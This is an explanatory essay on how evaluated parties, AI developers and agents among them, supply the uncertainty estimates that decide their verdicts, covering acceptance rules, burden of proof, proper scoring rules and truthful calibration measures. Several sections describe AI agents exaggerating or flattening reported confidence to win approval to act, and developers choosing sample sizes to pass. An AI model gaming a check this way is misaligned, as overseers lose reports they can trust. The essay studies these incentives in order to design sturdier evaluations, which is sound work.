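# When the Evaluated System Supplies the Uncertainty Estimates Its Own Evaluation Relies On

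## How reported uncertainty can decide a verdict

An evaluation compares a measured quantity with a limit to reach a verdict. For example, a software company tests how often its chatbot gives harmful answers, or a factory measures the dust in its chimney gas. The evaluated party is the model, developer, laboratory or firm being tested, and the evaluator is whoever sets the test and gives the verdict. No measurement is exact, so a careful report includes an estimate of how far off the result may be. Often the evaluated party supplies both the result and this estimate. If the verdict depends on the estimate, the evaluated party has some control over how strictly the evaluator judges it. Laboratories, drug regulators and bank supervisors have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, and people who test AI models now face it too.

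### Standard errors, intervals and acceptance rules

Suppose a developer puts 100 test prompts to a chatbot and finds 8 harmful answers. The measured rate is 8%. Another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably give a different figure, perhaps 5% or 11%, because chance decides which prompts land in the test. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tests where each answer counts as 0 or 1:

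standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. For 8 in 100, the standard error is 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many prompts.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it, in this case from about 2.7% to 13.3%. The "95%" describes the procedure. If the developer repeated the whole test many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. (The formula breaks down near zero. Ten prompts with no harmful answer would give a standard error of zero, which is absurd, and statisticians have other intervals for such cases.)

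Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what then happens. About 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. The same applies to intervals. A laboratory whose 95% intervals contain the truth 999 times in 1,000 is overstating its uncertainty, and one whose intervals contain it 700 times in 1,000 is understating it, but nobody can detect either error from a single report.

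An acceptance rule, which measurement specialists call a decision rule, turns the result into pass or fail. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, defines such a rule as covering both how a measured value leads to a decision and how uncertainty is taken into account. AI developers sometimes leave out how uncertainty is handled. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry before it is deployed, but gives neither a number of queries nor an interval with that limit. On a plain reading, a model that answers none of 10 queries meets the limit, but a model that answers one restricted query in five on average would also answer none of 10 about one time in nine.

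### Three ways to supply the uncertainty

The evaluated party can state its uncertainty explicitly, as an interval, a standard deviation, a confidence percentage or a hedge in words. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbots against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, gives a 95% interval for every safety score. The researchers scored 300 dialogues for one model on one set of attacks, compared with 537 for the other models, and they note that the smaller sample makes that model's interval wider on those attacks.

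A model can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". If a model answers 60 of the 100 questions on a medical exam and gets 54 right, it scores 90% when the evaluator counts only the answered questions and 54% when abstentions count as mistakes. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60% either way. A reader who sees only the 90% cannot tell whether the model was unable to answer the other 40 questions or skipped them because it might have been wrong.

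The evaluated party can affect the width of the interval without stating anything about uncertainty, because it decides how much data to collect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines a test reported in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. One such response in 82 prompts would have given the same measured rate, 1.2%, but an interval reaching up to about 6.6%. A developer can also collect several answers to each question. In an example of Miller's, with questions spread evenly from easy to hard, a second answer per question removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and further answers can raise the total reduction to at most two thirds.

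### One measured rate, two verdicts

Suppose the chatbot's limit is 5% harmful answers and its measured rate is 8%. An evaluator could fail the system only if the whole 95% interval lies above 5%, or pass it only if the whole interval lies below 5%. These two acceptance rules sound about equally careful.

| | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 8% | 8% |
| Standard error | 2.7 points | 0.86 points |
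| 95% interval | 2.7% to 13.3% | 6.3% to 9.7% |
| "Fail only if the whole interval lies above 5%" | Pass | Fail |
| "Pass only if the whole interval lies below 5%" | Fail | Fail |

Under the "fail only if" rule, the chatbot passes with 100 prompts and fails with 1,000, even though the chatbot and its measured rate are the same in both cases. The verdict changes at about 314 prompts. A developer that expects a measured rate near 8% and is allowed to choose the number of prompts would therefore benefit from stopping at 300.

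Under the "pass only if" rule, a chatbot with a measured rate of 8% fails at any sample size. If the measured rate is 3%, the chatbot fails with 100 prompts, because the interval extends up to 6.3%, but passes with 1,000, because the interval extends only to 4.1%. Here the small sample hurts the developer, who therefore has a reason to collect more data.

The two rules differ in who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side loses when the interval contains the limit and the evidence is therefore inconclusive. Reported uncertainty makes the test easier to pass if the evaluator bears that burden, and harder if the evaluated party does.

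Moving the burden still leaves developers with a reason to misreport, but they now gain by understating their uncertainty instead of overstating it. The developer with 3% on 100 prompts fails because its margin is 3.3 points, and it would pass if it reported a margin of 1.9 points.

### Who carries the burden in practice

Under ISO (1998), a standard for inspecting machined parts that later editions have replaced, a measurement close to the limit proves neither that a part conforms nor that it doesn't. The standard has one rule for a supplier who wants to prove conformance and another for a customer who wants to prove nonconformance.

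OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide, calls a rule that fails an item only on clear evidence "guarded rejection" and gives speeding tickets as an example. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit should write tickets only from about 107 km/h. By the same formula, a radar with twice the uncertainty would move the threshold to 114 km/h. Greater uncertainty therefore favors drivers, but the police choose the radar. A developer that tests its own chatbot under such a rule would benefit from greater uncertainty and also choose how to measure.

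Reported uncertainty can affect whether a factory is found to have breached an emissions limit. The British guidance *Monitoring stack emissions maximum uncertainty values for periodic monitoring* gives the example of a chimney reading of 11 mg of dust per cubic metre against a limit of 10. The measurement uncertainty is 15%, or 1.65 mg. Subtracting it leaves 9.35 mg, so the reading counts as an approach to the limit, which is less serious than a breach. If the uncertainty were 5%, the same subtraction would leave 10.45 mg, and the reading would count as a breach.

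A subtraction like this one favours imprecise instruments, so it matters how much a plant may subtract. For the automatic monitors on large combustion plants, the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) caps the 95% confidence interval at a percentage of the emission limit (10% for carbon monoxide). A revision by the European Union (2024) adds that the correction may not exceed the uncertainty of the measuring method, and gives the European Commission until 1 September 2026 to adopt a common method for taking uncertainty into account. A cap limits how much an operator can gain, but more uncertainty still helps the operator until the cap is reached.

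The evaluator could also ignore the interval and compare the measured value with the limit. OIML's guide calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because both sides bear the risk of a wrong verdict. That risk can reach 50% close to the limit. Under this rule, the evaluated system gains nothing by overstating its uncertainty, but a small sample still makes it easier to pass by luck. A chatbot with a true rate of 8% would show fewer than 5 harmful answers in 100 about 9% of the time, and would almost never show fewer than 50 in 1,000. The guide therefore describes pairing simple acceptance with a maximum permitted uncertainty. In its example of checking measuring instruments, the maximum is a third of the permitted error.

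Regulators sometimes shift the burden of proof. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) describes such a shift in the European Union's guidance on honeybees. Under the 2013 version, a pesticide counted as low-risk if a study found no significant effect on the bees, though a small study is quite likely to miss real harm. The paper suggests that weak studies may partly explain why the EU approved pesticides that it later had to restrict or ban. Under the 2023 version, the company must show that the loss in colony size is below 10%, in a test with a fairly generous error rate of 20%.

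Placing the burden on the evaluated party can also fail systems that deserve to pass. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems by a statistical upper bound on their failure rate. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very cautious because it assumes very little about the data. The paper acknowledges that developers might therefore have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough. The chatbot with a measured failure rate of 3% on 1,000 prompts would be one of them. Its 95% upper bound under Hoeffding's inequality is 6.9%, and it would need about 3,700 prompts at the same measured rate to get under 5%.

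How much proof to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, this regulator needs 915 prompts without a single harmful answer. For rates a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097. The section on accepting risk in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaces the earlier 1-in-20 figure with a promise of "appropriate safety margins". Once someone specifies its size, a margin inside the limit would put the burden of proof on the developer.

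### Strategic vagueness

Strategic vagueness is reporting more uncertainty than one has, or less information, because the acceptance rule or the score rewards it. A language model may do this because of its training. If training rewarded hedged answers, the model will hedge, whether or not it has anything like a plan.

Readers cannot tell from the resulting report whether the developer made the interval wide on purpose. A developer might report "8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 13.3%" in good faith because it had the budget to grade only 100 answers, or because it graded 1,000 and miscalculated the interval. A developer that stopped at 100 because of the acceptance rule would report the same figures.

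Uncertainty estimates are sometimes miscalculated. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong scores even on tests that give partial credit, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide. On reading tests, the intervals were probably too narrow, because the formula treats questions as independent when many of them share a passage. Nothing suggests that either error was deliberate.

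Wide intervals can also be correct. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when ignoring the grouping of questions by passage and 1.34 when allowing for it. If the 1,000 chatbot prompts were grouped as strongly, say as variants of a few dozen templates, the correct interval would run from about 2.9% to 13.1%, and the chatbot that failed under the "fail only if" rule would pass. An evaluator could hardly object to the calculation, but the developer may have chosen the templates.

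Changing who bears the burden of proof would distinguish honest intervals from strategic ones, because an honest interval would stay the same and a strategic one would shrink. Researchers can run this experiment on a language model by asking it the same questions under different scoring rules, but they mostly can't do so with a company. A long record of reports helps a little, since it can show that a company's intervals are too wide, but it can't show whether the company widened them deliberately or through incompetence.

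### Why evaluators ask at all

The main argument for continuing to ask the evaluated party for uncertainty estimates is that it often knows most about its own errors. Under ISO's standard, a measurement result is complete only if it includes information about its uncertainty. The standard distinguishes components of uncertainty calculated from repeated measurements from those based on experience or other information. An outsider with the raw scores can recompute the first kind, but the second is harder because it can depend on facts that a table of scores doesn't contain. For example, a developer may know that its automatic grader misses harmful answers written in slang, that 40 test runs crashed, or that some of the prompts leaked into the training data.

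An evaluator can also check a stated uncertainty. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet on the comparison tests that laboratories take, describes a score that divides a laboratory's error by an uncertainty that includes the laboratory's own estimate. A poor score can mean a bad measurement, a bad estimate of its uncertainty, or both. ISO (2011) warns that a customer and supplier may disagree about the estimate even after following all the instructions for calculating it.

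Ignoring uncertainty also penalises a model for admitting that it doesn't know. In the earlier medical exam, the model answered 60 questions, got 54 right and abstained on the other 40. If an abstention scores no better than a mistake, the model should guess. With four options per question, guessing on those 40 would raise its score by about 10 points to about 64, but it would also give people who rely on its answers about 30 more wrong ones. Proper scoring rules are the oldest attempt to remove that penalty without rewarding vagueness. Under these rules, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

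## Scoring rules that reward honest uncertainty, and where they stop working

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule assigns points to a stated probability based on the eventual outcome. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950 for weather forecasts. Suppose a model answers a question and reports a probability r that the answer is right. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is a penalty of (r − y)². A model that reports 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if its answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

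Now let p be the probability that the model really assigns to being right, which may differ from the r it reports. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r = p. An honest report therefore has the lowest expected penalty, and a misreport adds the square of its distance from p. For a model that is 80% sure, the expected penalty is 0.16 if it reports 80%, 0.17 if it reports 70% or 90%, and 0.25 if it reports 50%.

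Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some rules that sound sensible are improper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported probability r and the outcome y (1 or 0), a model that is 80% sure would have an expected penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% and only 0.20 for reporting 100%.

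Gneiting and Raftery show how much the choice of scoring rule matters with 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the typical error was about 1.55 times what the spread of the five runs suggested. They multiplied the spread by various factors to find which gave the best average score. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 for each of four proper scores. For the "linear score", which rewards a forecaster in proportion to the probability density placed on the observed value, it was 0.05, which amounts to claiming almost no uncertainty.

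The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which gives log r for a right answer and log(1 − r) for a wrong one. The expected score, p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r), is also highest at r = p. The two rules differ most in how heavily they penalize false certainty.

| Reported confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
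| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

An evaluator who worries about rare disasters may want the logarithmic score, because it separates a claim of 99% from a claim of 99.9%. But when the answer key is wrong, a model that is rightly certain of the correct answer gets an infinitely bad score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

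The statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971 what all proper scores have in common, and Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version. Draw a curve G(p) that shows the expected score of an honest forecaster for each belief p. For a proper score this curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. A report of r commits the forecaster to the straight line that touches the curve at r, and the height of that line at p is the forecaster's expected score:

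expected score = G(r) + G′(r)(p − r)

A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so no report has a higher expected score than r = p. The vertical gap between the curve and the line is the expected score lost by misreporting. With the Brier score, G is a parabola and the gap is (r − p)². *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the use of proper scores as a general method of assessing forecasts to the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

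### Scoring an interval

Laboratories and AI developers more often report an interval than a probability. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, a penalty with two parts:

penalty = width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside

Here α is the share of misses that the stated level allows. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Suppose the quantity follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the forecaster knows this. The honest 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645.

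| Reported 90% interval | Width | Average charge for misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 (overconfident) | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| ±1.645 (honest) | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| ±3 (vague) | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.02 |

The multiplier gives the honest interval the lowest expected penalty. If the forecaster moves both ends outwards by a small distance d, the penalty for width rises by 2d, while the penalty for misses falls by 20d whenever the truth lies outside. The two effects balance when the truth lies outside 10% of the time, which is the miss rate a 90% interval should have.

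### When abstaining pays

A test can also reward honest uncertainty without asking for any numbers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, the error penalty. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. That is positive only if p exceeds

t = L/(1 + L)

which is the correctness threshold. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so an evaluator who wants answers only above 75% confidence should charge 3 points per mistake, and one who wants 90% should charge 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and the model should always guess. On a test with four options per question, a penalty of one third of a point makes a blind guess worth nothing on average.

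In the medical exam from the previous section, the model got 54 questions right and 6 wrong, and abstained on 40. With L = 3, it scores 36. Guessing on the other 40 would have lowered its score to about −44. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks report right, wrong and abstained answers separately, which would let readers calculate the score for whatever L they think fits their use. But the model will have decided when to abstain based on the penalty in the test, if it responded to the penalty at all.

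*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer, and shows that the error rate can be calculated from how often it declines. Suppose that raising the confidence required to answer from 80% to 81% makes a system skip another 2% of the questions. It had about an 80.5% chance of being right on those, so skipping them removes errors on about 0.4% of all questions. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without an answer key. The calculation assumes that the system's probabilities are correct and that it skips questions when it should, so it is of little use to an evaluator who doubts either.

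A single threshold extracts little information. At t = 75%, a model that is 76% sure and a model that is 99% sure both answer. To learn more, the evaluator can ask for a confidence r and then apply many thresholds to it, counting the model as answering whenever r is above t. It helps to multiply all the points by 1 − t, which leaves the threshold where it was: a right answer now earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. Giving every threshold between 0 and 1 equal weight, the total is

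- r − r²/2 if the answer is right
- −r²/2 if the answer is wrong

These totals are half of y − (r − y)², which is the Brier score apart from a term that the report can't affect. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use this averaging to build rewards for training language models. When they weight the thresholds by 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasises those near 0 and 1, they get a version of the logarithmic score.

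Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no question is a weighted mixture of thresholds like this one. An evaluator who chooses a score therefore chooses which thresholds matter. If all the weight is on 90%, the score is still proper, but it doesn't distinguish a report of 91% from one of 99%. A strictly proper score needs some weight in every part of the range.

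### Calibrated reports that contain no information

Many evaluators look at calibration instead of a proper score because it is easier to explain. But a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish the questions it is likely to get right from the others. Suppose a test has 50 questions on which a model has a 90% chance of being right and 50 on which it has a 50% chance. If it reports 70% every time, it will be right on about 70% of the questions, so it is calibrated. A model that reports 90% and 50% is also calibrated, and its reports are more useful because they show which answers are more likely to be right. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference, with an average penalty of 0.17 for the varied reports and 0.21 for the constant one.

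Always reporting the same confidence can also defeat a safety check. Suppose an AI agent may act without human approval whenever it reports at least 60% confidence. An agent that always reports 70% passes every time, including on the 50 tasks where it is no better than a coin flip. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that ordinary calibration audits would not catch this, so they compare each report with the probability of success on that task.

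The constant report lacks sharpness, which is how narrow the stated intervals are or how decisive the stated probabilities are. But choosing the sharpest of several calibrated forecasters isn't safe either. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a quantity whose variability changes over time, using three methods of building 95% intervals.

| Method | Share of intervals containing the truth | Average width | Average interval penalty |
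|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the current mean and variability | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Minimises average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

An evaluator who checks only how often the intervals contain the truth would rate all three methods equally. The third has the narrowest intervals on average, but only because it shrinks its interval to a single point when the quantity is most variable. The interval score correctly ranks the first method best.

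### Calibration measures that can't be gamed

An evaluator might still want a separate measure of calibration, because a proper score mixes calibration with the difficulty of the questions. A perfect forecaster of coin flips receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 per flip, and a badly calibrated forecaster can average the same penalty on easier questions. The most common measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts by stated probability, compares each group's stated probability with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps.

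This measure rewards vagueness. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 50% has an error close to zero in a large sample. An honest forecaster states a different probability each time, so each group of events with the same forecast contains only one event, and the error is at least 1/3 whether or not that event happens. Evaluators usually put similar probabilities in the same bin, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all forecasts with their average never worsens the result on any calibration measure known before their paper, whatever the outcomes.

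Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast have another way to cheat. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of events in blocks of three: a coin flip, then an event that never happens, then one that always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5, so the honest record looks slightly miscalibrated. A dishonest forecaster waits for the flip. After heads, it says 50% for the event it knows won't happen, and after tails, it says 50% for the event it knows will. Exactly half of the events it forecasts at 50% then happen, so its calibration looks perfect. The problem extends beyond contrived sequences. The paper also proves that under smooth calibration error, a common refinement, honesty scores much worse than the best strategy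 whenever the events are independent and none is nearly certain.

Their remedy is to compute that error on a random subset of the forecasts. The forecaster can no longer be sure that a deliberate error will cancel an earlier accidental one, because the evaluator may count only one of them. Honest forecasts then score within a constant factor of the best possible. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) improves on this with a measure whose factor approaches 1 as the number of forecasts grows. Measures based on how much miscalibration harms decision-makers have the same weakness as the older ones. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) gives cases in which hedged forecasts score much better than truthful ones.

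For forecasts made all at once, as on most AI benchmarks, Hartline and colleagues found a measure that makes honesty exactly optimal. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random boundary between 0 and 1, and split the forecasts into those below it and those above it.
2. In each part, add up the stated probabilities, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of forecasts, and average over all possible boundaries.

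The expected result is the forecaster's real miscalibration plus a term for chance variation that the reports can't change, so the forecaster gains nothing by lying. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to questions with more than two possible answers.

The new measure removes the benefit of vagueness but doesn't penalise it. On the 100 questions above, always reporting 70% gets an expected error of 0.0017, and so does honestly reporting 90% on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones. Honesty has a small advantage if the evaluator draws the questions at random, so that the mix of easy and hard ones varies. An evaluator who wants informative reports still needs a proper score alongside the calibration measure.

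### What a bonus for acceptance does

Proper scores reward honesty on the assumption that the forecaster cares only about the score. But a developer also cares whether its model passes, and a laboratory cares whether it keeps its accreditation. If the reported uncertainty affects that verdict, only the score gives them a reason to report it honestly.

A smooth proper score is flat at the honest report, so small misreports barely change the expected score. With the Brier score, misreporting by 1 percentage point raises the expected penalty by 0.0001, and misreporting by 5 points raises it by 0.0025. Suppose the evaluator also gives a small bonus for hedging, equal to 0.1 × (1 − r), where r is the reported probability. A model that is 80% sure now does best by reporting 75%, because the bonus rises by 0.005 and the expected penalty by only 0.0025.

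The same thing happens with intervals. Suppose the evaluated party reports a 90% interval for a standard normal quantity, and the acceptance rule makes each unit of reported width worth k points to that party, as when a factory may subtract its measurement uncertainty from its emissions. The party's best interval then misses the true value with probability 10% × (1 − k). If k is 0.5, the best "90%" interval is actually the 95% interval, ±1.96, and its interval score is only about 4% worse than that of the honest report. If k is 1 or more, the score no longer limits the width, and a wider interval is always better for the party.

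Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, give the general formula for a small bonus. The best report moves away from honesty by approximately

(slope of the bonus at the honest report) / (curvature of the score)

where the curvature is G″, which is 2 for the Brier score. The score that the forecaster gives up is proportional to the square of the bonus. Cutting the bonus in half therefore halves the misreport, but it also cuts the penalty for misreporting to a quarter. No bonus with a slope is small enough to leave honesty optimal.

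A different proper score can shrink the misreport. The logarithmic score has curvature 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 50% and about 21 at p = 95%. Doubling the Brier score would give the same curvature at 50%, but near certainty the logarithmic score would still be much harder to distort.

Lovén and Tarkoma mostly discuss AI agents that exaggerate their confidence, because in their model a confident report gets the agent permission to act. Lovén and colleagues note that if approval became less likely as stated confidence rose, agents would understate their confidence under the same formula. Whether agents overstate or understate their confidence depends on the acceptance rule, as it did with the "fail only if" and "pass only if" rules in the previous section.

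Both of those rules have a sharp cut-off, so misreporting helps a developer only if it moves the report far enough to pass. The developer will do so if passing is worth more to it than the score it loses. The chatbot described earlier had a measured harm rate of 8% on 1,000 prompts, a limit of 5% and an honest 95% interval from 6.3% to 9.7%. To pass under the "fail only if" rule, the developer would have to stretch the interval down to 5%, which means reporting a margin of 3 points instead of 1.7. If an auditor later measured the true rate and applied the interval score, the stretch would increase the developer's penalty by about 2 percentage points on average. Whether that deters the developer depends on how much it cares about the penalty, and releasing a commercial model could easily be worth more to it.

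Catching small misreports takes a lot of data. A formula in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* implies that about 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect a 5-point exaggeration with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting a 1-point exaggeration takes 25 times as many.

### Removing or cancelling the stake

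The simplest fix is to keep reported uncertainty out of the acceptance rule. Lovén and Tarkoma observe that if every report leads to the same verdict, a strictly proper score is enough to make honesty optimal again. The evaluator can still publish the report or use it to find weak spots in the test, but the verdict must then ignore uncertainty or use an estimate from another source.

An evaluator who wants to use the report can instead try to cancel the forecaster's interest in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and asks a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%, and a booking is worth 0.05 Brier points to the forecaster. With an ordinary Brier score, the forecaster will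 report 40% whenever the real chance is between about 18% and 40%. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty optimal only if it equals a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision. Here the mayor would deduct 0.05 points whenever she rents the hall, so that the forecaster gains nothing from the booking and has only the score to consider.

This requires the mayor to know what the booking is worth. If it is actually worth 0.06, the remaining 0.01 is enough to make the forecaster report a 30% chance of rain as 40%. Boutilier shows that with smooth scores the largest possible misreport shrinks only with the square root of the mayor's error about the booking's worth. He suggests curving the score more sharply near the point where the decision changes.

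The mixture of thresholds shows why this helps. Suppose the mayor adds a bet at the 40% threshold, so that any forecast of 40% or more also earns 0.6 if it rains and loses 0.4 if it doesn't. On average, the bet breaks even if the real chance of rain is 40% and loses if it is lower. With this bet, a leftover stake of 0.01 justifies a misreport of only about 1 point instead of 10.

Keeping the decision rule secret helps less. A forecaster that is unsure where the threshold lies has less reason to misreport, but Boutilier notes that it will still misreport if it thinks the threshold is probably close.

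Lovén and Tarkoma suggest accepting dishonest reports and raising the approval threshold to compensate. In their example, an evaluator wants to approve any action with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 Brier points to the agent. An agent will exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points to get approval, since 0.3² = 0.09. If the evaluator sets the threshold at 70%, agents with a real chance of at least 40% will report at least 70%, and the others won't find it worthwhile. The evaluator then approves exactly the right actions, although every agent with a real chance between 40% and 70% lies. But the right threshold depends on how much approval is worth to the agent. If it were worth 0.18 points, agents with a real chance of only 28% would pass the 70% threshold, and above 0.36 points no threshold would work. The reports would also mislead anyone who used them for another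 purpose.

The remaining option is to make the score the only payoff, for example by accepting whichever systems score well enough. This is hard because a cut-off on the score creates a new reason to misreport confidence. If passing a one-question test requires a Brier penalty of 0.04 or less, a model that is 60% sure will certainly fail if it reports 60%, and has the best chance of passing if it reports at least 80%. Over many questions luck averages out, and a model that would pass comfortably has little to gain from exaggerating, but one that expects to fall just short can still improve its chances by doing so. Rankings have a similar effect. Lovén and colleagues cite work on forecasting competitions in which a winner-takes-all prize led to exaggerated forecasts.

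Even a forecaster who is paid its score may report less confidence than it has if it dislikes risk. Suppose a forecaster receives 1 minus its Brier penalty, and its utility is the square root of that payment, so a loss lowers its utility more than an equal gain raises it. If it is 90% sure, it maximizes its expected utility by reporting about 83%. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) examines which scores would keep such a forecaster honest. An evaluator could adjust the payments to offset the forecaster's attitude to risk, but would first need to know what that attitude is.

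Scoring also requires an outcome, and the evaluator's verdict can prevent that outcome from being observed. If a regulator rejects a system because of its reported failure rate, nobody deploys it, and the reported rate can't be checked against its failures in use. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasters who predict the result of each action a decision-maker might take. No score in that setting can strictly reward honesty about the actions not taken, and in one example the forecaster improves its score by steering the decision-maker to the worse action. Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring confidence on test questions with known answers, since those answers are available whether or not the system passes.

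## Who must prove what, when the applicant chooses the sample size

Most approvals depend on a statistical test rather than a score, and the applicant (the evaluated party seeking approval) often decides how much data the test uses.

### Presuming safety or presuming danger

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is rejected only if the data would be surprising if it were true. If a chatbot is allowed at most 5% harmful answers, the null hypothesis can be "the harm rate is at most 5%" or "the harm rate is at least 5%". The evaluator also sets a significance level, usually 5%, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true.

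A test can pass a chatbot whose true rate is above the limit (a false pass) or fail one whose true rate is below it (a false fail). If the null hypothesis is that the chatbot is safe, the significance level caps the chance of a false fail but not of a false pass. If the null hypothesis is that it is unsafe, the reverse holds. The chance of the uncapped error depends on the test's power, which is its chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis and generally grows with the sample size.

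Suppose the chatbot's true rate is 10%, twice the limit, and the evaluator presumes safety. With 20 prompts, the chatbot fails only if it gives at least four harmful answers, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would give three or more about 7.5% of the time. The table shows how often this chatbot passes each kind of test, next to a safer one with a true rate of 2%.

| | 20 prompts | 100 prompts | 500 prompts |
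|---|---|---|---|
| Presuming safety: harmful answers allowed | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| Chatbot with a 10% rate passes | 87% | 45% | 0.5% |
| Chatbot with a 2% rate passes | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Presuming danger: harmful answers allowed | cannot pass | 1 | 16 |
| Chatbot with a 10% rate passes | 0% | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| Chatbot with a 2% rate passes | 0% | 40% | 97% |

If the evaluator presumes safety and lets the developer choose the sample size, the developer has an even better chance of passing with two prompts than with 20. The chatbot would fail only if both answers were harmful, so it would pass 99% of the time.

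If the evaluator presumes that a chatbot is dangerous, the chatbot can't pass with fewer than 59 prompts, because one whose rate of harmful answers is at the limit would give 58 harmless answers in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. For a limit of 1%, Kaur puts the minimum at 299 prompts. Under the same presumption, the safer chatbot fails 60% of the time with 100 prompts, so its developer has a good reason to pay for 500.

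### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

A developer might want to show that a new version of its chatbot is as safe as the old one. An ordinary test takes "no difference" as its null hypothesis. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that failing to reject this hypothesis is consistent with both equivalence and too small a sample. Statisticians have standard tests for such questions that reverse the burden of proof.

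The guide's remedy is for researchers to declare a margin before the experiment, which is the largest difference they would still call "the same". A non-inferiority test then checks whether the data rule out the new version being worse by more than the margin. An equivalence test also checks whether the data rule out its being better by more than the margin. The usual method for testing equivalence, called "two one-sided tests", requires researchers to reject two null hypotheses: that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and that it is better by at least the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

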